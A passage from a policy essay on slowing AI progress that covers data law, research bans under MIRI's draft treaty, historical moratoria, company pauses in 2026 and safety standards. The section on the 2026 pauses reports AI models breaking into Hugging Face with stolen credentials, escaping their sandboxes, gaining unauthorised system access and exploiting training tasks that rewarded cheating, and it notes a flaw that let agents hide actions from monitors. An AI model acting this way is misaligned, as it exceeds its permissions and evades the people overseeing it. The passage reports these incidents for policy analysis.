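Developers also still have old copies of the text. The C4 dataset, for example, comes from a crawl in April 2019, years before most of these sites objected. If newspapers refuse while propaganda sites don't, newcomers are left with worse text, which could make a new model less reliable without delaying it.

### Meta's pause in Europe

Privacy law has caused clearer delays, mostly to products. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. For AI training, the two realistic options are to ask for consent or to claim a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not override. In May 2024 Meta told its European users that it would train AI on their Facebook and Instagram posts from 2007 onwards, relying on legitimate interest and letting people object. The privacy group NOYB complained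 to 11 national authorities, and in June Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish authority, which supervises Meta.

Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, compares this with events in Britain, which has much the same law. Meta paused there too, then made it easier to object, and in September announced it would go ahead. In the EU, the Irish authority referred the matter to a board of national regulators, which published an opinion on 17 December but left decisions about individual models to each country's authorities. Arnal counts 46 potentially different interpretations, from 27 member states, 16 authorities in the German states and three neighbouring countries. She concludes that uneven implementation, rather than the regulation itself, is holding back innovation, and that start-ups suffer most because they lack the resources to deal with an unpredictable system.

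Meta began training on European posts in late May 2025, after a court in Cologne refused to stop it. Its pause had lasted about eleven months in the EU and three in Britain. If the law itself requires roughly three months, procedure added the other eight in the EU. The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers one company and the British regulator never formally approved Meta's plan. But it supports Arnal's argument better than a comparison with the United States would, since Britain and the EU share a law.

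The pause did not stop Meta from releasing models. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, both before the company had started training on Europeans' posts. Europeans did have to wait until March 2025 for Meta's AI assistant. Similarly, Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT left Italians without the service for about a month while OpenAI's research continued. Arnal's complaint therefore gives little support to people who want slower AI, because these delays affected European customers and hardly affected the people building the next model.

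### Who can afford to comply

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026) argues that if training is not fair use, only the largest companies will be able to pay for the data, and many open-source developers will have to do without it. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also doesn't want AI developers to be free to ignore copyright altogether, because it expects publishers would then restrict access to more information.

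Gyges, in *Some Rough Notes on AI Policy*, thinks lawsuits slightly inconvenience large companies until they make their data legal, for example by scanning books, but do real harm to small companies and academics. Most plaintiffs who can afford to sue are also large, and they generally settle for a licensing deal.

Neither source measures the effect, and Wikimedia has an interest in cheap data. The largest payment also came from a large company. But ROSS, which was making a search engine for lawyers that nobody considered dangerous, is an example of the effect. It shut down in early 2021, more than five years before the appeals court ruled, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. It is the only developer in these cases that data law clearly stopped.

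To avoid such lawsuits, Gyges would prefer a compulsory licence with a set fee, like the American one for cover songs. This would be fairer to small developers and small authors, and would slow AI even less than the present uncertainty does.

### Barnett's objection to an alliance with artists

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, argued against using artists' grievances to slow AI in December 2022. Digital artists were then protesting against AI-generated pictures on the portfolio site ArtStation, and a few reportedly wanted to hire a lobbyist for stricter copyright law. Some of Barnett's friends thought that people worried about extinction from AI should join them. Barnett didn't mind people saying that they favoured a delay for other reasons, but he thought it unwise and mildly dishonest to campaign for the artists' own proposals just because they were better than nothing.

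Barnett's main complaint was that the proposals were poorly targeted. A shortage of data would lead to different AI systems than a shortage of computing power, and some of those systems are easier to align than others. Artists want to protect their incomes, so their rules would favour the safer systems only by coincidence. Barnett wanted rules designed for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The risk of an overhang was a secondary concern.

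Restrictions on data could directly hurt safety research. Barnett imagined a law that let commercial models learn only from works in the public domain. Talking to such a model might feel like talking to someone from 95 years ago. A more serious problem is that a strict copyright law might keep researchers from getting data they think would help with alignment. Today they can usually get such data unless it is private. Nobody knows yet which data will be useful, so an arbitrary restriction might remove data that alignment needs.

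Barnett also worried about locking in a poor system. Once a legislature has adopted one set of rules, it is hard to replace, even if everyone later agrees that another would be better. He made an exception if very powerful AI was less than five years away. In that case, a badly designed rule might be the only one available, and backing it would be desperate but sensible. Otherwise he expected more chances to regulate, and he thought campaigners should simply say they feared human extinction, which is a natural concern.

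Four of his five years have passed, so anyone who expected such AI by the end of 2027 could have used the exception from the start. The court cases support his main point. Alsup distinguished between bought and stolen books, which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The fear about safety research remains untested, because no country has limited developers to old books.

Critics of using lawsuits to slow AI warned that lost cases set precedents. So far, the *Bartz* lawsuit has produced a ruling in favour of training, which a lawyer for Anthropic said after the settlement "remains the law today". That overstates the ruling's legal weight, since it is one trial judge's decision.

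### Replies to Barnett

Someone who had organised climate protests replied that Barnett had assumed too quickly that the artists would reject better policies. Safety advocates could take a well-designed proposal to them, explain how it would solve their problem, and work with whoever agreed. The organiser also expected hostility to AI to grow whatever the safety movement did, especially if people lost their jobs. Bad rules might then pass anyway, with nobody involved who could improve them. In climate politics, scientists and protesters had kept apart, which had made both less effective.

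Others went further and wanted safety funders to pay for artists' lawsuits. One supporter compared this to a fight over a coal power plant, in which the neighbours object that the plant will spoil the view and that its planning permission is faulty. An environmental group cares about neither objection, but the supporter argued that it would be foolish not to help the neighbours, because delays and legal costs might stop the project. Supporters also pointed out that artists want companies to ask before training, so payment alone would not satisfy them, and that lawsuits can begin without a treaty among governments.

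Critics of the lawsuits argued that royalties would probably satisfy most artists and do nothing about the risk of extinction. They expected appeals to take too long and feared that nuisance suits would alienate sympathetic people inside AI companies.

*Bartz* is a reasonable test of these predictions and mostly supports the critics. The case took two years from filing to final approval, and Anthropic kept training models throughout. By April 2026, owners had claimed payment for 91.3% of the eligible books, while only 350 had opted out in time. Taking the money doesn't prove that they were content, since refusing it would have meant suing Anthropic separately. But the case differs from the power plant example because the authors never stopped the training, whereas neighbours who delay a plant stop what they object to for at least a while.

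The climate organiser's reply is more convincing. A lawsuit over past copying leaves little room for writing new policy, whereas artists and safety advocates could negotiate over a bill before either group committed to it. They would have to agree on something both want, such as public records of training data. Authors could use those records to claim payment, and inspectors would need them to enforce almost any limit on data.

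Privacy campaigners might be useful allies too, though probably not for a slowdown. One campaigner, who had worked on internet policy since the 1990s, told people in AI safety that it was misguided to speculate about slowing AI research and that they should try to change its direction. The campaigner said the privacy movement had failed to stop companies and governments from collecting everybody's data, but had done better at limiting how they may use it. The movement's demands for fairness and explainability had influenced laws such as the GDPR, as well as AI research, because computer scientists had to work out what a fair model would be.

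These campaigners care much more about what a model does to people than about how large it is. The campaigner therefore thought they would be poor partners for a ban on models above a certain size, but natural partners for more research on aligned models. Meta's experience in Britain fits this description. Meta got its training data, and the regulator got it to give people clearer notices, a simpler way to object and more time to do so.

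## Limits on research and publication

A developer that loses data can make up part of the loss with better methods. Limits on research would slow the discovery or spread of those methods. These limits take four main forms. Researchers can decline to do the work, or do it and withhold the results. Funders, companies or a whole profession can suspend a particular kind of experiment. Governments can ban research that makes AI training more efficient.

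### From private refusal to public law

People who refuse to work on advancing AI have to enforce that refusal themselves, perhaps with some pressure from colleagues. Grace puts refusal first on her list of ways to slow AI, suggesting that people not devote their lives or their millions to AI progress. People can also try to persuade other researchers, funders and chip makers to stop. If persuasion fails, they can negotiate with these groups, offer them payment or criticise them in public.

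When researchers refuse to work on frontier AI, others can usually take their place, so the effect of refusing depends on how rare their skills are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 interview with David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI laboratory. He said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. If he was right, a few dozen refusals could delay a model. But companies can raise salaries and train replacements, and many of these researchers chose the field because they want to build AGI.

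An author, employer or journal can decide to withhold results, which slows everyone except the discoverer. Suppose five companies each find a different fifth of the improvements that together triple the efficiency of training in a year. Each becomes three times as efficient if they all publish everything, but only about 1.25 times as efficient if they all keep everything secret. Real discoveries overlap and employees change jobs, so secrecy would slow progress less than this. Frontier developers already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons, so today's rate of progress includes some of the effect.

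Withholding a finished model slows progress much less. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared malicious uses, and it delayed GPT-4 for seven months of alignment testing, according to MTS Live's *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*. But OpenAI had already described how GPT-2 worked, and two computer science graduates trained their own copy within months.

Grace suggests changing the publishing system so that scientists lose less by withholding results. A journal could check a result, announce only that it had accepted the paper, and record who was first. It would release the details later and pay the scientists who took part. This would work best in a field where researchers need journals, but AI researchers usually post their papers online themselves.

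A moratorium requires agreement on what to stop and when to resume. Whoever pays for the experiments or owns the computers can enforce it. A legal ban also covers people who have not agreed to stop, so it needs inspectors and penalties.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, from MIRI's technical governance team, have drafted a treaty that sets out a legal ban in detail. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs of 10^22 to 10^24. DeepSeek-R1's training run, from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would ban repeating it.

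The team calls research restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea", but wants them because AI could still become more capable through better algorithms if only compute were capped. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the smallest cluster of chips that inspectors have to watch shrinks by two thirds each year, and eventually home computers become dangerous. The team also worries about sudden jumps, and about entirely different approaches to AI that might need far less compute.

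The draft would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At half the chips' peak 8-bit speed, such a cluster would take about two years to train a model that requires 10^24 operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after four years the cluster could train an equally capable model in about nine days. If they became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, it would need nearly five months.

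Article VIII restricts research only if it "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification", where ASI is artificial superintelligence. This includes:

- Methods for training general-purpose AI that significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it needs.
- Methods for training at scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute limits.
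- Advances in making AI chips or their components.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling stay legal if they don't advance general abilities. Safety research as such has no similar exemption.

Much depends on what "significantly" and "dramatically" mean, which a Research Controls division with a representative from each member state would decide. It would classify restricted research as either controlled (permitted under monitoring) or prohibited. It would answer researchers' questions and could move the boundary as the technology changed. Member states could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research.

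Article IX describes how governments would enforce the research limits. Each country would have an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalises violations, and gives people a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident. The United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI companies. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of banned research.

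A country could request an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours, but the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and whistleblowers.

### How fast algorithms improve

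The estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses it, and puts the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar at only about 1.3-fold. Other estimates of algorithmic progress range from well below threefold to several hundredfold.

The same invention saves more compute in a large training run than in a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the estimate by Ho and colleagues at a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency over ten years, or 2.7-fold a year. Its own estimate for the same period is 3,360-fold, or about 2.25-fold a year. For very small models, trained with 10^16 operations, the gain could be as little as 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year, which is slower than the growth in computing power under Moore's law.

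The 3,360-fold gain is the product of three parts:

- About 350 comes from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer.
- Another 3.7 comes from adopting Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters.
- The remaining 2.6 comes from improvements that help equally at every scale.

On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain for training runs of the size common in 2023. Ho and colleagues had estimated that the Transformer reduced the compute needed only 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

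*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures savings more directly, by finding new models that match older ones with less compute. The savings range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. There are few such pairs of models, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. Small differences in release dates can also badly distort the result. If a model appears one month after another and needs a fifth of the compute, a careless annual estimate would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

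These estimates matter for the design of a research limit. If progress consists of many small improvements, a rule that stops half of them will reliably slow it. But if most of the gain comes from one invention per decade, the rule might stop hundreds of papers and miss that invention. Google researchers presented the Transformer in 2017 as a better method for machine translation, so a censor would have had little reason to block it.

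### The same cut with and without more compute

A rule that slows algorithmic progress has a very different effect depending on what happens to compute. If compute grows c-fold a year and algorithms improve a-fold, effective compute grows a × c-fold. The time it takes to grow a thousandfold is

t = ln 1000 / (ln c + ln a)

In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You calls fivefold annual growth in compute ambitious but possibly feasible. At that rate, with threefold annual algorithmic progress, the answer is 6.91 / (1.61 + 1.10), or about 2.6 years. The table shows the result if a research limit reduces algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year.

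| Growth of compute | Algorithms improve 3× a year | Algorithms improve 1.5× a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 2.6 years | 3.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 2× a year | 3.9 years | 6.3 years | 2.4 years |
| None | 6.3 years | 17 years | 10.7 years |

The same limit on research delays AI progress by less than a year if compute keeps growing fivefold, and by more than a decade if compute is frozen. Even a perfect ban on algorithmic progress would only lengthen the 2.6 years to 4.3, because growth in compute would be enough to reach the same point. The effect of limits on research therefore depends heavily on whether compute is also limited.

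The calculation treats the two inputs as independent, which they aren't. Researchers need compute to test new methods, and if the largest gains appear only in large training runs, a freeze on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. The figures in the bottom row also depend heavily on which of the disputed estimates is used. With compute frozen, a thousandfold gain would take three years if algorithms improved 10-fold a year and 8.5 years if they improved 2.25-fold a year.

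MIRI's combination of a compute cap and a research ban therefore makes sense on its own terms. The ban alone is much harder to justify, because it would require governments to watch thousands of researchers and delay a thousandfold gain by less than two years at best.

### Physicists, biologists and their funders

Scientists have tried to limit what they publish before. After German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish work on chain reactions. The attempt failed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in the spring of 1939.

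A voluntary limit on publishing uranium research succeeded in 1940, after the war had begun. The physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee under the US National Research Council, and journal editors sent it papers on uranium before printing them. Journals could record the date they received a paper and print the paper after the war, so authors kept their claim to be first. Government secrecy replaced this voluntary system as the American bomb project grew.

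The policy kept some important results from Germany. Louis Turner's paper on how uranium could yield the element later named plutonium was not published until 1946. Szilard also persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that very pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists tested less pure graphite and chose heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much this mattered. However, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, concluded from their absence that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

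Breit needed the cooperation of only a few editors and authors, and nearly all of them feared the same enemy. AI research has many more authors, who work for rival companies in rival countries. A few large employers can keep their own methods secret, but they do this to stay ahead of each other.

The recombinant DNA moratorium was narrower. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones. In February 1975 around 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with guidelines that matched precautions to estimated danger. The guidelines still ruled out a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

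The moratorium had lasted about seven months, and scientists seem to have kept to it. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

It was easy to tell whether an experiment fell under the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, and few laboratories could do such experiments. Most of these laboratories needed public grants, and their own staff would have been the first to catch anything that escaped. Scientists could also expect to resume once they had agreed on precautions. Some of these conditions also hold for AI. A training run in which a model can write code and reach the internet is fairly easy to define, and isolating the model is a bit like biological containment. But companies stood to gain very little from recombinant DNA in 1974, whereas frontier AI developers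 already have billions of dollars in sales.

The third precedent, a pause on some gain-of-function research, relied only on government funding. Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, for example to find out which mutations would let bird flu spread between mammals. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It also asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about twenty projects, and officials later exempted some of them.

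The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review of each risky proposal before funding it. Officials then approved two influenza projects like those that had started the controversy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause until officials wrote a stricter policy.

The government could enforce the 2014 pause easily because it paid for the work, but it had no such control over laboratories with private or foreign money. The same limit would seriously weaken a funding pause in AI. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Withdrawing research grants would hardly affect a company like that and could seriously harm universities. To put similar pressure on a frontier developer, a government would have to control something the company can't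 easily buy elsewhere, such as advanced chips.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some of their own work. The table gives the main cases.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the tasks and software used for reinforcement learning | About a month from April | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | Resumed |
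| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Tests and most training had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Resumed without internet access |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Still on hold |

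Most of these pauses followed an accident. In July, OpenAI's models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then reviewed the affected projects one at a time. The two-week pause in training came later, prompted by both the break-in and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI said that the security work had caused great cost and delays to frontier research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused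 AI development over safety.

On 18 August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It also introduced monitoring that uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 20% overhead on all of OpenAI's work would cause a one-time delay of about six weeks. The new monitoring covers only part of that work, so the delay should be smaller.

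The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their isolated environments and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training after 11 days.

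Anthropic's first long interruption came before any of these accidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that by spring the company was adding training tasks faster than it could check them. Some tasks rewarded cheating, and others could be solved only by cheating. During the April freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and put them back only after fixing them. The summer pause came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

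Anthropic delayed pretraining because it wanted better security for the model's parameters and better alignment before it trained the next generation, Amodei says in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). No accident led to the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and running finished models. It is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If the improvements are not good enough by January, the company will wait longer.

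However, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has continued its smaller research projects, and that Amodei acknowledges they will make up for part of the delay. This is a small version of the problem in the worked example, but with the inputs reversed, because Anthropic has held back a large use of compute while letting its algorithms keep improving.

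Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so the delay had not yet cost it any sales. But the blog also found that Anthropic's October prospectus listed the delay as a risk to investors. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the delay is probably real.

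These pauses resemble the recombinant DNA moratorium more than a research ban. They covered specific activities and ended, or will end, when the company is satisfied with its precautions. But no funder or professional body could have stopped a company from resuming early. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pauses between companies and countries.

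The pauses also did little to slow the search for better algorithms. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. He wants the United States to use the pause to show China that it is serious and then negotiate a slowdown.

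### Policing ideas

An idea is much easier to hide than a data centre. A new training method may fit in a few pages, and people who have read them can't be made to forget it. MIRI's own list of precedents includes American export rules that treated encryption as a military technology until 1996. Despite these rules, Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP spread abroad from 1991, and prosecutors dropped their investigation of him.

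Scher and colleagues reply that few people matter to AI progress. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that the main conferences attract about 70,000 people. They think a determined intelligence service would notice a large secret project, but admit it might miss a few researchers working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers. Millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, so many of those who could break a ban would be outside the group that inspectors could interview.

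Grace objects to the habit of dismissing any rule that fails to stop every dangerous project. She seems right about slowdowns, since a rule could halve the rate of algorithmic progress even if a tenth of researchers ignored it. Her argument offers less support for MIRI's treaty, which is supposed to prevent superintelligence altogether and would fail if one secret project succeeded.

### Academic freedom and safety research

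Under the draft treaty, a professor could break the law by teaching a course on efficient training. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

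MIRI suggests that governments start by limiting the funding and publication of research, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. It admits that an authoritarian government could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor training. But it thinks superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power, which would be worse. This argument is convincing only to people who already think superintelligence may come soon. Others would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against a speculative danger.

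Some safety research could become illegal, because the treaty lets officials decide how to treat methods like RLHF that serve both safety and capabilities. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The reviewers could find this only because OpenAI gave them access. A publication limit would need to guarantee such access so that companies couldn't use the limit to hide their failures.

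The company pauses restricted safety research less than other work. OpenAI gave safety and alignment projects priority when it moved work to its more secure systems. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research, and exempts safety and security work from the wait. But a company that decides which of its own projects are exempt can interpret the exemption broadly.

### Research done by AI

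MIRI's plan for interviews and employment checks assumes that people do the research, but AI systems now do a growing share of it. According to Scientific American, Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code it adds to its systems, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that a METR study published in November found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. These figures come from a single company, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more ideas. Still, if a company can run thousands of agents, it matters less that only 5,000 people have the right skills.

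Scher and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on the training of new ones. They warned that checking what a finished model is being used for would be much harder. An agent searching for a better training method may look a lot like one fixing a customer's software.

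On the other hand, the more of the research AI does, the more a limit on compute also limits research. A human researcher can think about algorithms anywhere, but thousands of AI agents need chips in a data centre, which inspectors can find.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days applies this idea to one tool, a company's newest model. A regulator would only have to judge whether the company had used the model for capabilities research too early, rather than judge every new method, and could extend the wait. Inspectors would still need to distinguish such use from safety research done with the same model. OpenAI's September pause was easier to check because it covered all internal use of its frontier models, but this meant that its safety researchers couldn't use them either for 11 days.

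## Standards, testing and licensing

Amodei's waiting period would delay every new model by the same amount of time, however safe the model was. A standard delays a developer only until it meets a written requirement, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or protecting its parameters from theft. That makes standards easier to defend than a plain delay, and most AI safety regulation so far consists of them. How much they slow development depends on who checks the requirement and what happens to a developer that fails to meet it.

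### How a requirement becomes binding

The European Union has the most formal procedure. Its AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or help run critical infrastructure. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out what companies should do in practice.

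1. A joint committee of experts, JTC 21, drafts a standard.
2. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft, a stage called the Enquiry. Normally they vote again on the final text.
3. The Commission checks whether the published standard matches the law. If it does, the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
4. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity". Authorities then assume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they find evidence that it doesn't.

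A company may ignore the standard and prove another way that it obeys the law, but few will want to take that risk. For most high-risk uses the company checks its own compliance, but for some an outside body must do it. National authorities can inspect a system later and order it off the market.

Under a licensing scheme, an official has to approve a product before anyone may sell it, as with new medicines. Some proposals would also require approval before a company trains an AI model. At the other extreme, a company writes its own safety policy, and the law only requires it to publish the policy and follow it. The company can rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it weakened its commitment to pause.

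### Cost, waiting and refusal

Spending on compliance leaves a developer less money for chips, but if it adds 2% to the cost of training and compute grows fivefold a year, the developer reaches any given level of compute only four or five days later. Waiting for tests or a licence slows a rich company much more than the expense does.

Suppose a company develops a new model every six months, and a regulator requires a three-month safety test. The table shows when each model comes out.

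| Model | No test | Test runs alongside the next project | Model must pass before the next training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 9 |
| Second | Month 12 | Month 15 | Month 18 |
| Third | Month 18 | Month 21 | Month 27 |
| Fourth | Month 24 | Month 27 | Month 36 |

If a company can start its next project during a three-month test, every release is three months late, but the delay doesn't grow. If it has to wait for the result, each cycle takes nine months instead of six, and the rate of progress falls by a third. The fourth model is then a year late and the tenth two and a half years late.

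A test that only delays release also lets the company use the model internally from month 6. This matters more now that AI agents do part of the research, because the company can use the unreleased model to help develop its successor.

The nine-month cycle holds only if nobody makes progress during the test, but staff could use that time to prepare data and try out new methods in small experiments. The company could also halve the number of tests by putting twelve months of development into each model, so that six months' worth of progress would take seven and a half months on average. That would be bad for safety, because testers would see fewer models and each would be a bigger jump from the last. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a test after every fixed increase in compute or capability.

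A test that every model passes can cause no more than the basic delay, but each failure adds to it. Suppose repairs take two months and retesting takes another three. If a quarter of all attempts fail, the average cycle rises from nine months to about 10.7. If half fail, it rises to 14 months, and if nine in ten fail, it rises to 54, which makes the standard close to a ban.

### Reactors and genetically modified crops

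Alexander cited nuclear power in the United States and genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe as industries held back by clumsy rules. Both industries stalled, but only partly because of regulation.

American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and ordered none for about three decades afterwards. The physicist Bernard Cohen, who supported nuclear power, blamed regulators. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he estimated that their constantly changing requirements had quadrupled the cost of a reactor. By his figures, the inflation-adjusted cost of labour and materials had roughly doubled, and construction time had grown from seven years in 1971 to twelve in 1980, which doubled the total cost again, partly because utilities paid interest for longer.

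Cohen attributed both increases entirely to regulation, which probably overstates its effect. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in a 2020 *Joule* paper that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Even this study can't fully separate the causes, because changing the rules halfway through construction also creates more work for supervisors.

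Reactor orders also fell because growth in electricity use slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis and interest rates rose. Orders had stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the stricter rules that followed can't have caused the collapse, although they made the remaining plants more expensive. A 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that construction costs fell in South Korea, where reactors also had to meet safety rules, so regulation doesn't have to make each new reactor more expensive than the last.

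AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that the American rules also seem to have held back nuclear research in other countries, which still build reactors to pre-1970 designs. If so, one large country can slow a technology well beyond its borders. But other governments also had to consider the same accidents and cheap fossil fuels, so it is hard to tell how much the American rules contributed.

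European governments approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004. The chemical company BASF applied for permission to grow a GM potato in 1996, got it in 2010, and gave up on the European market two years later. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is harmful, and most have done so for all or part of their territory. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain.

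Slow approval doesn't explain why Europe grew so few GM crops, since American farmers planted them on an enormous scale despite a long wait. Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2017) found that approval took an average of 1,763 days in the EU between 1996 and 2015, and 2,467 days in the United States from 1998 onwards. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the American one includes field trials and most EU approvals were only for imports. In Europe, governments refused to approve cultivation, shoppers disliked the products and supermarkets stopped selling them. The EU still imported GM soya for animal feed, so its rules restricted what Europeans grew much more than what they used.

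AI differs from both industries in ways that mostly make it harder to stop. A half-built reactor earns nothing while its owner pays interest. A model also loses value quickly while it awaits approval, but the chips that trained it can do other work. Utilities could burn coal instead, and farmers could plant ordinary seed, but a company that depends on the latest AI models may have no good substitute. Regulators acted on GM crops before many Europeans depended on them, whereas hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots.

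Data centres are probably the closest parallel to nuclear power, since they are large, expensive and unpopular with their neighbours. American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In an exit poll the law firm cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. When Alexander argued against a hostile campaign in 2022, most voters had little reason to care about AI.

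### Europe's late standards

The Commission originally wanted the technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. JTC 21, one of the largest committees in European standardisation, missed that date. It needed broad agreement, and parts of the AI Act had no existing standard to build on. In October 2025 the standards bodies approved a shortcut for the most delayed drafts. If the Enquiry vote is positive, they skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. CEN and CENELEC (2025) called this an exceptional and temporary measure. They also let a smaller group finish these drafts. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS.
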